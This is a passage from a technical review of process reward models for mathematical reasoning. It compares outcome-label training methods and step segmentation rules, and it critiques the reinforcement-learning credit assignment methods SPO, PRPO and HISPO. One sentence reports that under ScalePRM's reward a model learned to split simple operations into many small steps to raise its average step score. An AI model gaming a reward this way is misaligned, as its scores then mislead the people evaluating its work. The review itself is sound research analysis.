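One of Gao and colleagues' ablations shows a trade-off between the two aims. Giving more weight to early prefixes in the IPVRM loss raised ProcessBench F1 on Qwen3-0.6B from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered Best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving more weight to late prefixes lowered ProcessBench F1 to 37.2 and raised Best-of-N accuracy to 46.5%. The Llama-3.2-1B results changed in the same directions. Most of the failing labels on correct steps also occur in early prefixes, so those labels don't seem to do much harm.

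*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger contrast between reward models used in beam search, which here means extending each of four partial solutions in eight ways and keeping the four that the reward model scores highest. Search with a model trained to predict the outcome from every step reached 75.2% on MATH500, compared with 59.8% for a PRM trained on human judgements of correctness. The second model apparently had much less training data, a fifth of PRM800K, so the size of the gap is unreliable. But its direction makes sense, because predicting which partial solution is likely to succeed helps the search even when none of them contains a mistake.

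### Other links between outcome and step

Any method that learns step scores from outcome labels must assume something about how the outcome depends on the steps. IPVRM assumes that the outcome is a random observation of every prefix's chance of success. Other methods make different assumptions, and some aim to estimate correctness instead of the chance of success.

**Expected final reward.** Nikulkov makes nearly the same assumption as IPVRM, but with an ordinary reward model that outputs a number instead of a log-ratio. The score after any token should equal the expected score of the finished answer. The usual preference loss trains only the last score, $r_K$, so Nikulkov adds two penalties for each solution:

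$$0.1 \sum_{k} (r_k - r_{k+1})^2 + 0.01 \sum_{k} (r_k - r_K)^2$$

Training holds the later score in each pair fixed and moves the earlier score towards it. The penalties correspond to two standard ways of training a value function, predicting the next estimate and predicting the final result. Nikulkov states that the resulting scores reflect the expected outcome, not the intrinsic quality of the prefix, and finds that they match the expected reward only approximately.

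With Llama-3.1-8B and the same underlying maths data as the implicit PRM, this method scored 44.9 on ProcessBench. The implicit PRM scored 43.2 with DPO and 42.8 with cross-entropy. Almost all of the lead over DPO comes from OlympiadBench, where this method scored 6.8 points higher, and DPO did better on GSM8K. The step-labelled model in the comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3, but it is nine times as large, so the gap is weak evidence of the value of step labels alone.

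**The weakest link.** Jia and colleagues aim at correctness. They assume that a solution is right if every step is right and wrong if at least one step is wrong. Their PRM gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ of containing an error and combines these into a prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Prefixes that look more faulty get more weight. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\hat p$ approaches the highest $p_t$. Taking that maximum was the rule that had turned their PRM into an ORM. A larger $\alpha$ spreads the training signal over more steps. They prove that for a small enough $\alpha$, and under mild conditions on the data, the ideal solution to the training problem labels every prefix correctly.

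Their main experiments use $\alpha = 1$, which may be too large for this guarantee. Suppose the PRM marks Janet's five visible lines perfectly, with $p = 0, 0, 0, 1, 1$. At $\alpha = 1$, the combined prediction is 0.64 and the loss is 0.44. Marking all five lines as faulty would reduce the loss to zero. The only pressure against this comes from correct solutions with similar openings, much as in IPVRM. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the perfect marking gives a prediction of 0.99 and a loss of almost zero. Jia and colleagues chose 1 because it gave the best F1 on ProcessBench's MATH problems, and they acknowledge a trade-off between theory and practice.

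The method was trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions, using only whether the final answers were correct. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.5 for an implicit PRM and 38.1 for PQM, the best of the methods that use rollout labels. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 37.6, compared with 30.9 for the implicit PRM. On the hardest problems, from Omni-MATH, the larger model found the first error in only 11.3% of flawed solutions, and its F1 of 19.9 was below the implicit PRM's 25.1.

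In a further experiment, Jia and colleagues reduced the human step labels on 30,000 PRM800K solutions to one label per solution, which recorded whether it contained any error. Trained on these labels with $\alpha = 0.2$, Qwen3-4B scored 64.3, nearly as high as the same model trained on the full step labels. This is the best evidence so far that a PRM can learn where errors are from one label per solution. But these labels satisfied the weakest-link assumption exactly because people had read every step, whereas a final-answer check doesn't establish whether every step is correct.

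Jia and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumption fails. They replaced 20% of the error-free solutions with flawed ones that were still labelled correct, and F1 fell only to 62.0. This suggests that lucky answers aren't the main reason for the much lower score on Math-Shepherd, although the two experiments also differ in base model and training solutions.

**Breaking and repairing.** The weakest-link rule doesn't suit solutions that correct their own mistakes. Gan and colleagues instead treat the reasoning as being in one of two states after each step, valid or containing an unresolved error. Their PRM estimates the probability $b_t$ that step $t$ breaks valid reasoning and the probability $r_t$ that it repairs an earlier error. The probability $g_t$ of a valid state is then

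$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,r_t, \qquad g_0 = 1$$

The outcome label trains $g$ after the last step, and because each value of $g$ depends on the previous one, the training signal reaches earlier steps too. Suppose $g$ is 1 before Janet's mistaken addition and the PRM gives the addition a break probability of 0.8. Then $g$ falls to 0.2. If the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.1, $g$ rises to 0.27.

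This structure allows for recovery but doesn't determine where an error occurred. Without repairs, the final $g$ is the product of the terms $1-b_t$, so its logarithm is a sum. Putting a high break probability at line 4 or at line 5 gives the same final value, so the original problem of splitting a total remains. Repairs add more ways to reach that value.

Gan and colleagues address this by also training on human labels from a fifth of PRM800K, so their headline ProcessBench score of 65.8 isn't an outcome-only result. Their ablations separate the two sources, with Qwen3-4B as the base model:

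| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and step | 65.8 | 74.4 |
| Step only | 58.3 | 72.0 |
| Outcome only | 56.2 | 74.2 |

Outcome labels alone were enough for picking answers, but using both kinds of labels helped with locating errors. When Gan and colleagues stopped the outcome signal from reaching earlier steps, ProcessBench F1 fell by 4.0 points, so outcome labels carry some information about where errors are. Removing repairs lowered it by only 1.3 points, as one might expect, since ProcessBench only tests whether a model can find the first error.

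The outcome-only score of 56.2 is unusually high, perhaps partly because of the labels. A language-model judge had ranked and filtered the solutions in the dataset they come from, which removed some solutions that reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Like the reduced PRM800K labels, these labels contain more information than a check of the final answer.

The ProcessBench results of the four methods, using outcome labels only, are:

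| Method | Base model | F1 | Implicit PRM in the same study | Step-labelled model in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPVRM, Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 45.6 | 42.2 | None |
| Expected final reward, Nikulkov | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9 | 43.2 | 78.3 (72B, much more data) |
| Weakest link, Jia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 32.5 | 38.1 (rollout labels) |
| Breaking and repairing, Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | Not tested | 58.3 (a fifth of PRM800K) |

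The base models and training data differ too much to rank the methods against each other. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels, which scored 56.5, is a fairer reference point for the first three rows than the 72-billion-parameter model. Methods that check only final answers still score at least ten points lower. The results that match or exceed 56.5 used labels that people or a language model assigned after examining the reasoning.

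## Do better-placed boundaries make a better reward model?

Implicit PRMs do not require choosing step boundaries during training, but most PRMs still learn from labelled steps. The work on adaptive segmentation implies that these PRMs learn more from labels at well-chosen positions than from the same number of labels at line breaks. A clean test of this claim would change only the boundaries, but the published comparisons change several other things as well.

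### What changes along with the boundaries

At least five other differences can make one PRM better than another:

- The base model. AdaptiveStep's two maths PRMs were nearly 14 points apart on GSM-Symbolic, with identical boundaries and labels.
- The training solutions, which depend on both the problems and the model that wrote the answers.
- The number of rollouts. If a partial solution has a 10% chance of success, the hard estimate labels it good 57% of the time with 8 rollouts and 81% of the time with 16. Extra rollouts therefore make hard labels more lenient.
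- The number of labelled positions, since more boundaries give the PRM more labels to learn from.
- The rule for combining scores, because the minimum, the product and the average all react to the number of steps.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a clear example of the last problem. One of its reinforcement learning reward formulas gave 40% weight to the average correctness of the steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps, because extra correct steps raise the average. With one wrong step, the average is 0.75 over four steps and 0.9 over ten.

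Training details that have nothing to do with boundaries can matter even more. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to divide their own solutions into "chunks", each with a single purpose. They then trained a judge that writes out its reasoning about a chunk before giving a verdict. The 7-billion-parameter judges below all learned from chunks by the same generator:

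| How the judge was trained | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Hard estimates | 53.8 |
| Labels that also count the change in success rate | 61.9 |
| Labels from the ratio of success rates after and before the chunk | 60.5 |
| Ratio labels, without balancing good and bad | 47.9 |
| Ratio labels, with a verdict but no written reasoning | 47.9 |

Choosing the better label rule added 8 points here, although the choice made little difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Balancing the labels added almost 13 points. Without balancing, 56.5% of the labels were good instead of 50%, and the judge passed steps too often. A new boundary rule could easily change the share of good labels by that much, for example by cutting more often early in a solution, where fewer errors have occurred. Xiong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning amplified the bias, so ordinary classifiers may be less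 sensitive to label imbalance. Still, if a segmentation study doesn't report its label balance, any gain might come from a change in that balance rather than from better boundaries.

### What the two main comparisons hold fixed

AdaptiveStep and EDU-PRM are the main evidence for cutting at uncertain tokens. They control for different things:

| | AdaptiveStep against Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM | EDU-PRM against retrained Math-Shepherd |
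|---|---|---|
| Base model | Same in some pairs | Same |
| Problems | Different | Same |
| Solutions | Different | Probably different |
| Rollouts | 8 from one model, against 8 from several models or 16 | Leaves of a tree, against separate rollouts |
| Number of labelled positions | Different | Not reported for Math-Shepherd |
| Combining rule | Minimum, over different numbers of positions | Not stated |

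For mathematics, Liu and colleagues compared their PRMs with released models, so every row of the first column differs in at least one comparison. In guided decoding, AdaptiveStep also had the advantage of training on mid-line positions.

The minimum rule also tends to penalise solutions with more scoring positions. Suppose that each score given to a correct solution has an independent 5% chance of being far too low. A correct solution with two scoring positions then has about a 10% chance of getting at least one such score, and one with ten has about a 40% chance. The rule therefore tends to penalise solutions with many lines when steps are split at line breaks, and solutions with many uncertain tokens when they are split by confidence. Solutions with many uncertain tokens may well be wrong more often, so AdaptiveStep could gain accuracy this way even if its PRM judged individual steps no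 better than a line-break PRM does.

### Moving the positions where a PRM gives scores

Liu and colleagues ran one experiment that helps to check this. They took trained PRMs and changed only the positions at which they read the scores. Each PRM picked from 64 solutions, first using its usual scoring positions and then using five random positions in each solution:

| PRM | Usual positions | Accuracy at usual positions | Accuracy at five random positions | Change in correct picks |
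|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPRM-L | Low-confidence tokens | 90.45 | 90.22 | −3 |
| ASPRM-M | Low-confidence tokens | 85.82 | 86.96 | +15 |
| Math-Shepherd | Line breaks | 86.50 | 86.20 | −4 |
| ER-PRM | Line breaks | 88.70 | 87.71 | −13 |

The paper doesn't name the test set, but the percentages are consistent with the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, and the last column is calculated on that assumption. With that many questions, the standard error is 0.8 points at 90% accuracy and about 1.0 at 86%. If the two accuracies in each row came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of their difference would be between 1.2 and 1.3 points, which is larger than any of the four differences.

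This calculation overstates the uncertainty, because both results in a row use the same questions and apparently the same candidate solutions. If $d$ questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d}$ questions. ASPRM-M's gain of 15 would be two standard errors if 56 questions had changed, and ER-PRM's loss of 13 would be two standard errors if 42 had. Liu and colleagues don't report $d$, or whether they repeated the test with other random positions, so neither difference is firmly established.

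In these results, low-confidence tokens had no clear advantage as places to read a score, and one of the two AdaptiveStep models did better at random positions. Scoring every solution at five positions also removes any penalty for having many uncertain tokens, and ASPRM-L lost only three correct picks as a result. The penalty therefore doesn't seem to explain much of AdaptiveStep's Best-of-N accuracy on these problems. It is unclear whether the five random positions always included the end of the solution. If they did, the PRM's input could include the final answer under both rules, which would make the results similar wherever the other positions fell.

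Liu and colleagues interpret the test differently. They credit the varied positions in AdaptiveStep's training data for ASPRM-L losing less accuracy than ER-PRM when the positions changed. But Math-Shepherd, which was trained on steps split at line breaks, lost 0.30 points, almost the same as ASPRM-L's 0.23. ER-PRM's loss exceeded ASPRM-L's by ten questions, which is weak support for any explanation.

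More importantly, the experiment changes where researchers read the scores but not where the training labels are. Both ASPRM-L results come from a model trained on labels at low-confidence tokens. If those labels improved its scoring, they would improve it at random positions too, and the test wouldn't reveal the benefit. Testing for that benefit would require training a second PRM on the same solutions with labels at line breaks.

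Other researchers already rely on PRMs working when step boundaries move. *PRPO* scores segments at entropy peaks instead of at markers such as "Step", on the grounds that this is more robust and works with any model. *InfoDensity* uses steps separated by double line breaks to analyze ProcessBench solutions, but uses blocks of 50 tokens for reinforcement learning, because a model that is still exploring may format its text irregularly. The position test gives these choices some support for picking answers, but it didn't measure how well PRMs locate errors.

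### EDU-PRM and the effect of greedy decoding

*More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the EDU-PRM paper, has better baselines. Besides testing released models, it retrains Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM on EDU-PRM's data and base models. OmegaPRM, from the 2024 automated-supervision paper, also builds a search tree but divides solutions by a fixed rule. The shared data probably consists of the same problems rather than the same solutions, because EDU-PRM produces its solutions by forking.

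The "Sample" version of EDU-PRM, trained on sampled instead of greedy text, is the most informative one for judging the boundaries. Here are the 72-billion-parameter results, in per cent. The first three columns show how often the PRM correctly judged whole ProcessBench solutions, and the last four show Best-of-64 accuracy:

| PRM, 72B | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad | GSM8K, Best-of-64 | MATH, Best-of-64 | Olympiad, Best-of-64 | College maths, Best-of-64 |
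|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 74.5 | 77.8 | 71.0 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 24.7 | 14.3 |
| OmegaPRM, retrained | 90.5 | 79.8 | 66.1 | 90.0 | 61.4 | 24.4 | 14.3 |
| EDU-PRM, sampled | 71.0 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 88.2 | 60.3 | 24.1 | 14.1 |
| EDU-PRM, greedy | 94.2 | 88.4 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 14.9 |

The greedy version of EDU-PRM beat both retrained baselines on all seven measures. The version with sampled text scored slightly below Math-Shepherd on all seven. Both versions use the same entropy rule to decide where to fork, so the rule alone can't explain the greedy version's lead. Cao and colleagues attribute this lead to more consistent reasoning and less noise.

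Entropy boundaries may still have some value. EDU-PRM's tree labels may be worse than Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, and better boundaries could have made up for that. Greedy decoding might also work well only with forks at uncertain tokens. A version that decodes greedily and forks at line breaks or random tokens would test this, but Cao and colleagues don't include one.

The smaller models give a more favourable result. At 7 billion parameters, the sampled version beat the retrained Math-Shepherd on all four Best-of-64 tests, by 3.9 points on MATH and 5.2 on OlympiadBench. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap there. But the retrained Math-Shepherd was a weak baseline. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 16.9% with two candidates to 13.8% with 128. On whole-solution judgements, Math-Shepherd beat the sampled version on GSM8K and MATH and was 0.2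 points behind on OlympiadBench.

Neither paper's appendix reports the missing control, a PRM trained on the same solutions with the cuts moved to line breaks. AdaptiveStep's appendix gives statistics on where the cuts fall, dataset sizes and examples of cuts. EDU-PRM's gives detailed scores, training settings and the effects of different thresholds when generating candidates.

### Why ProcessBench can't settle the question

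ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can locate errors, but it may not be better suited than Best-of-N to comparing boundaries, because its steps are the paragraphs that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked out before the experts began labelling. Qwen altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and Zheng and colleagues removed solutions whose final answers had changed. Solutions average about 5 paragraphs for GSM8K and almost 9 for OlympiadBench.

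ProcessBench doesn't use a PRM's own step boundaries. Gan and colleagues, who were still using the benchmark in September 2026, estimate the probability that the reasoning is valid at the end of each paragraph and predict an error in the first paragraph where it is below 0.5. ProcessBench can therefore show whether training on certain boundaries made a PRM judge better in general, but it doesn't measure whether the PRM can locate an error more precisely than to a paragraph.

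ProcessBench's fixed paragraphs may also favour PRMs trained on semantic steps, which could score well because their training steps resemble those paragraphs. Yang and colleagues modelled their re-division on the ProcessBench procedure, and Xiong and colleagues used a language model to create the chunks their generator learned from.

Letting each PRM use its own boundaries would create a different problem, because the step that contains the error is easier to identify when there are fewer, longer steps. If the whole solution were a single step, a PRM would only have to detect that something was wrong.

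In a fairer benchmark, annotators would mark the exact words where the first error occurs. Each PRM would be scored on how far from that mark it places the error, with a penalty for flagging sound solutions. In Janet's solution, the mark would be at the mistaken plus sign. A PRM that flagged the error at "music", a few tokens later, would score better than one that flagged it only at the end of the line. Experts might agree less often on exact words than on paragraphs, where they already disagreed often.

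### Studies that come close

A limited search for studies from 2026 that train PRMs on the same solutions and vary only the segmentation found none. Zheng and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, say that the field has no principled way to decide where a logical thought begins and ends. That would be a reason to compare several imperfect rules, but most related studies change something else:

- *GRPO-VPS* (2026) compares adaptive segments with equal-length ones, but in reinforcement learning and with unequal numbers of segments.
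- Hu and colleagues add merged steps to the original ones, so the PRM gets more training examples as well as coarser steps.
- Yang and colleagues compare two PRMs trained on identical solutions and steps, but with different labels. The same design with the roles reversed would answer the question about boundaries.
- Xiong and colleagues include an ablation with and without chunking. In their method, though, chunking involves fine-tuning the generator, which changes the solutions themselves, and it leaves about a third fewer steps to label.

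Two studies described earlier changed little besides the boundaries, but neither trained a PRM. Shang and colleagues prompted a critic instead of training one, and found a clear benefit from grouping an agent's actions by subgoal. Lu and colleagues shortened existing preference data and found no benefit from confidence cuts.

Repeated training runs are also rare. Wang and colleagues, who make a model write "### Step" headings, acknowledge that they ran each experiment only once, and they list flexible segmentation and evaluation over several seeds as open directions. A seed fixes the random choices made during training, so training with several seeds shows how much results vary by chance. The differences between boundary rules may be only a point or two, and a single run of each rule can't show whether such a difference is due to chance.

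### An experiment that would answer it

The experiment needs no new method. It could use one generator, one base model for the PRMs and about 50,000 solutions with saved token probabilities:

1. Choose solutions with at least four line breaks before the end. Place four boundaries in each solution under each of four rules: four of its line breaks, four random tokens, the four tokens with the lowest confidence, and four breaks chosen by a language model to separate units of meaning. Every rule also gets a label at the end of the solution.
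2. Run eight rollouts from each position with the same model, and save the number that succeed. Researchers can compute both hard and soft estimates from the same counts.
3. Train one PRM per rule from the same base model, with the same training settings and the same balance of good and bad labels. Repeat this with at least five seeds, and draw new random boundaries each time.
4. Test every PRM at the positions chosen by all four rules, using both the minimum and the last score.

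The four rules need 17 labelled positions per solution, 16 inside it and one at the end. Eight rollouts from each position make 136 completions per solution and 6.8 million in total, less than half the roughly 15 million for AdaptiveStep's maths data. The 20 training runs would take additional compute.

Equal numbers of rollouts don't guarantee equal computation, because completions from early positions are longer. Position can also affect what the PRM learns, since a label near the start of a solution carries different information from one near the end. In the EDU-PRM experiments, forks often occurred very early. A second set of random boundaries, with the same distribution of positions as the low-confidence tokens, would show whether uncertainty matters or only position.

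Fixing the number of boundaries in every solution also prevents AdaptiveStep from giving more labels to solutions where the model was often uncertain, which may be one of its advantages. A second version of the experiment could keep the total number of labels equal and let the number per solution vary.

The 5,000 MATH test problems that Cao and colleagues used would be enough to detect fairly small differences in Best-of-N accuracy. If two PRMs choose from the same candidates, and on 5% of the problems exactly one of them picks a correct answer, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points. A one-point gain would then be detectable, provided it was also larger than the variation between seeds.

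A more direct test would be to cut new solutions at random positions, run 64 rollouts from each cut and compare the success rates with the PRMs' scores. PRMs trained on soft estimates are supposed to predict these success rates, and random cuts don't favour any of the adaptive rules. Measuring error location as well would require solutions with the first mistake marked at the exact words.

If low-confidence boundaries beat both kinds of random boundary, that would directly support AdaptiveStep's central claim. If they only matched the random boundaries, its main benefit would be less labelling, and using every second or third line break could work just as well. Line breaks might also do worse than random tokens, which would suggest that a label at the end of a line often gives the PRM the same information as the previous label. The result could differ for code, where lines depend more on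 the surrounding code, so the experiment should include programming problems as well as mathematics.

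## Which granularity helps when the rewards train a model

Reinforcement-learning researchers have compared boundary rules more directly than researchers who train PRMs have. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of text with a positive advantage, meaning text that increases the expected reward, and lowers the probability of text with a negative advantage. Granularity here means how much text shares one advantage.

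GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, based only on the outcome. If Janet's solution fails, GRPO makes the correct piano sum less likely along with the mistaken addition. This unwarranted penalty partly averages out because the same sum also appears in successful solutions, but that takes many samples.

PPO estimates an advantage for every token using a second model, the critic, which predicts the prefix value. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the critic's predictions are often unreliable, partly because it is trained on only a few solutions to each problem. Estimating advantages from rollouts would avoid the critic, but running rollouts after every token takes a lot of compute, and most tokens change the chance of success too little for a few rollouts to detect.

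### The advantage of a segment

Guo and colleagues estimate one advantage per segment, the difference between the prefix values at its two ends:

$$A_k = V(s_{t_{k+1}}) - V(s_{t_k})$$

Here $s_{t_k}$ is the question and the text before segment $k$, and $V$ is the prefix value for the model in training.

Suppose the model's chance of solving Janet's problem is 70% at the start, 75% after the piano sum, 12.5% after the mistaken addition and zero after the wrong answer. The three segments then have advantages of +0.05, −0.625 and −0.125, which add up to −0.70. The total is always the final reward minus the starting chance, so the boundaries only affect how it is divided among the segments. Without its scaling by the spread of rewards, GRPO would give every token an advantage of about −0.70.

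With nine rollouts at each end, the standard error of an advantage can reach 0.24, so a drop of 0.625 can be distinguished from noise but a rise of 0.05 can't. The estimates are unbiased, so their errors average out over many solutions, but noisier estimates slow learning.

### Counting uncertain tokens

For short solutions, Segment Policy Optimization (SPO) works as follows:

1. Sample a solution and mark every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9. Guo and colleagues call these tokens cutpoints.
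2. End a segment after every fifth cutpoint.
3. Run nine rollouts from each boundary and subtract neighbouring success rates to get the advantages.
4. Apply PPO's loss with each segment's advantage, but only to the cutpoint tokens in that segment.

The method computes advantages from the current model's rollouts instead of training a reward model, so there is no PRM to exploit. However, each round of training needs new rollouts.

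The threshold of 0.9 is much looser than AdaptiveStep's, and a single uncertain token doesn't create a boundary. The aim is to give every segment the same number of places where the solution could have gone differently. Counting only uncertain tokens makes sense because a nearly certain token can't change the prefix value much. If the chance of success is 75% and the model writes a token that had a probability of 0.95, the new chance must lie between about 74% and 79%, because the other possible tokens account for only 5% of the average.

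This also applies to confident mistakes, because if the model is almost sure to write the wrong sign, the prefix value is already low before the sign appears. Cutting by confidence is therefore better justified for dividing up changes in value than for locating errors. But the limit on changes in value applies to each token separately. A run of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a joint probability of 0.36, so a long passage without cutpoints can still change the outcome.

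Guo and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about selling trees. The model should multiply 24 maple trees by $300 but writes "600", and the digit 6 is a cutpoint. The next line contains no cutpoints, so splitting at line breaks would use nine rollouts on it and yield almost no information.

### Most of the gain doesn't need both parts

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.1-billion-parameter model, RhoMath, on GSM8K and then trained it with reinforcement learning. SPO reached 56.7% on the test questions, 6 to 12 points above PPO and GRPO. Their ablations separate the segment advantages from the restriction to uncertain tokens:

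| Advantage | Update applied to all tokens | Update applied only to tokens below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One per solution (GRPO) | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| One per segment (SPO) | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Either change to GRPO gives most of the gain on its own. Restricting the update adds 7.9 points without segments or extra rollouts, and adding segments then gives another 3.1. Guo and colleagues suggest that the restriction directs credit to the tokens that matter and may also reduce overfitting. GRPO overfit in this experiment, with training accuracy rising while validation accuracy levelled off early. Some of the improvement from segments may therefore come from reduced overfitting rather than more accurate credit.

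### Cutpoints, fixed lengths and line breaks

The most relevant ablation keeps the task and compares three ways of dividing a solution:

| Rule | Number of segments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every fifth cutpoint | Fewest, under three on average | Best test accuracy |
| Equal numbers of tokens | Three per solution | Lower |
| Line breaks, as in VinePPO | More than with cutpoints | Lower |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that the cutpoint rule performed best even though it used the smallest sampling budget. This makes the result more convincing, because their other tests suggest that extra segments help slightly. Ending a segment after every two cutpoints did a little better than ending one after every five. Ending one after every 100, which leaves most short solutions whole, did much worse.

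The discussion ranks the three rules without giving the size of the differences or specifying whether all three used the restricted update, which improved results by 1.7 points with cutpoints. The comparison also lacks a random rule with the same number of segments, which would show whether uncertainty matters or whether two or three cuts anywhere would work as well.

The advantage over line breaks didn't carry over to a larger model. When Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO only matched VinePPO's accuracy. It used far fewer segments than VinePPO, which has about eight steps per solution on this dataset, so the cutpoints reduced the number of rollouts.

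### Fixed lengths for long reasoning

Guo and colleagues drop the cutpoint rule for long solutions. They argue that a segment of several hundred tokens will almost always contain some uncertain ones, so they have less need to look for them. Equal lengths also suit their tree-based method of estimating values, which takes less compute. The model writes six continuations of 600 tokens, extends each in six ways, and then finishes each of those in six ways, giving up to 216 solutions per problem. A segment's value is the average success of the solutions below it, and its advantage is that value minus the average for its siblings. Unlike the labels from EDU-PRM's trees, these averages aren't biased towards unlikely tokens, because SPO samples its branches from the model's own probabilities.

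They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on MATH, with solutions limited first to 2,000 tokens and later to 4,000. The accuracies on MATH500 are in per cent:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO with fixed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO's lead over GRPO is 11.6 points at the tightest token limit but only 0.8 points, or four problems, when the model has room to finish. SPO mainly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, similar to what Li and colleagues achieved with their 350-token blocks. That is useful, but it isn't much evidence of better reasoning.

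The tree version also did well on GSM8K with segments of 30 tokens, coming second to the cutpoint version and ahead of VinePPO, which splits at line breaks. The methods differ in more than their boundaries, but the tree version's arbitrary cuts didn't prevent good results.

### PRM scores for segments cut at entropy peaks

SPO needs rollouts because it has no reward model. *PRPO* (January 2026) scores each segment with an existing PRM, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. To choose the segments, PRPO takes the five tokens with the highest entropy in a solution, drops any within ten tokens of one it has kept, and cuts the solution at the rest. A solution therefore has at most six segments, whatever its length.

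Every token in segment $i$ gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{r_i - 0.5}{0.289} + \big(R - \bar R\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the PRM's score, $R$ is the outcome reward and $\bar R$ is the average outcome for the group of solutions. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Suppose correct solutions earn 1, wrong ones earn −1, and half of the group is correct. In a wrong solution, a segment that scores 0.9 gets an advantage of +0.38 and one that scores 0.1 gets −2.38. Training can thus reinforce a good passage even though the answer was wrong.

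The outcome term is essential. When the researchers trained a model on the PRM scores alone, its responses got shorter and eventually became meaningless strings. They think low scores early in a solution make the model less likely to generate the whole opening, so it rarely reaches the later parts that would have scored well.

The main comparison includes two other ways to use the same PRM. Accuracies on 500 MATH problems are in per cent:

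| Method | Use of the PRM scores | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| PRM-Avg | Their average joins the outcome reward | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE | The lowest score dominates | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | Each segment keeps its own score | 64.4 | 72.0 |

The smaller model solved 16 more problems when trained with PRPO than with GRPO, but only two more than with PRM-Avg, which gives a single reward to the whole solution. Most of the gain therefore came from using a PRM rather than from assigning credit more finely. Combining PRPO with PRM-Avg raised the smaller model's accuracy to 66.0% but lowered the larger model's to 70.6%.

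*PRPO* also reports the segmentation ablation with the largest differences in this literature. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, entropy cuts reached 64.4%, equal-length segments 29.8% and random cuts 2.4%. The researchers explain that random and equal-length segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so any reward for them is partly misplaced. But GRPO, which gives the whole solution one reward and so mixes them too, reached 61.2%.

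More likely, the two weaker runs collapsed. The base model scored 49.8% before training, with four worked examples in its prompt, so training with random cuts apparently destroyed abilities the model already had. Another variant in the same paper kept the entropy cuts and changed only how it normalised the PRM scores. Its accuracy reached 64.0% and then fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch, so this kind of training can fail even with entropy cuts. Entropy cuts may make a collapse less likely, but establishing that would take several runs of each rule. The ablation also doesn't test line breaks, the usual alternative.

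### Segments that weight the update

*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) uses entropy segments to change how strongly the outcome affects each part of a solution, without estimating which segment was good.

It smooths the entropy along the solution and picks local peaks above the 60th percentile, with a minimum spacing of 64 tokens. Each segment then gets a share $w_k$ of the solution's single advantage:

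$$w_k = \frac{e^{\bar H_k}}{\sum_j e^{\bar H_j}}$$

Here $\bar H_k$ is the average entropy in segment $k$. Average entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 give shares of 24%, 29% and 48%. Each token gets an equal part of its segment's share, so a token in a 100-token segment gets twice the weight of one in an equally uncertain 200-token segment. Length can easily affect a token's weight more than entropy does.

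HISPO also uses segments to limit each update. PPO and its relatives compare the new probability of some text with the old one, and stop rewarding a change once the ratio moves too far from 1. GRPO applies this limit to each token, and GSPO, another variant, applies it to the whole solution. HISPO applies it to each segment, using the geometric mean of the segment's token ratios.

All segments of a wrong solution still get a negative advantage. In Janet's case, the correct piano sum would also become less likely, and it would lose more probability than the mistaken addition if the model had been less certain about the piano sum than about the addition. HISPO can therefore make learning steadier or change which segments it emphasizes, but it can't separate good steps from bad ones.

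Lai-Dang and Shin trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with HISPO and with GSPO. Averaged over six test sets, HISPO's accuracy was about 1.3 points higher, but they had used the same test sets to choose each method's best checkpoint. When they sampled new solutions from those checkpoints, the difference shrank to 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −1.48 to 2.01. This interval covers variation between problems but not between training runs. Only MATH500 showed a clear gain, of 2.45 points.

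Lai-Dang and Shin's only boundary ablation changes the minimum spacing. HISPO's average accuracy on three test sets was 42.5% with a spacing of 32 tokens, 43.6% with 64 and 41.2% with 128, so it beat GRPO's 42.1% only at the two shorter spacings. They leave comparisons with fixed and random boundaries to future work, and acknowledge that their results don't show that segmentation caused the gains.

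### Why single tokens are expensive to judge

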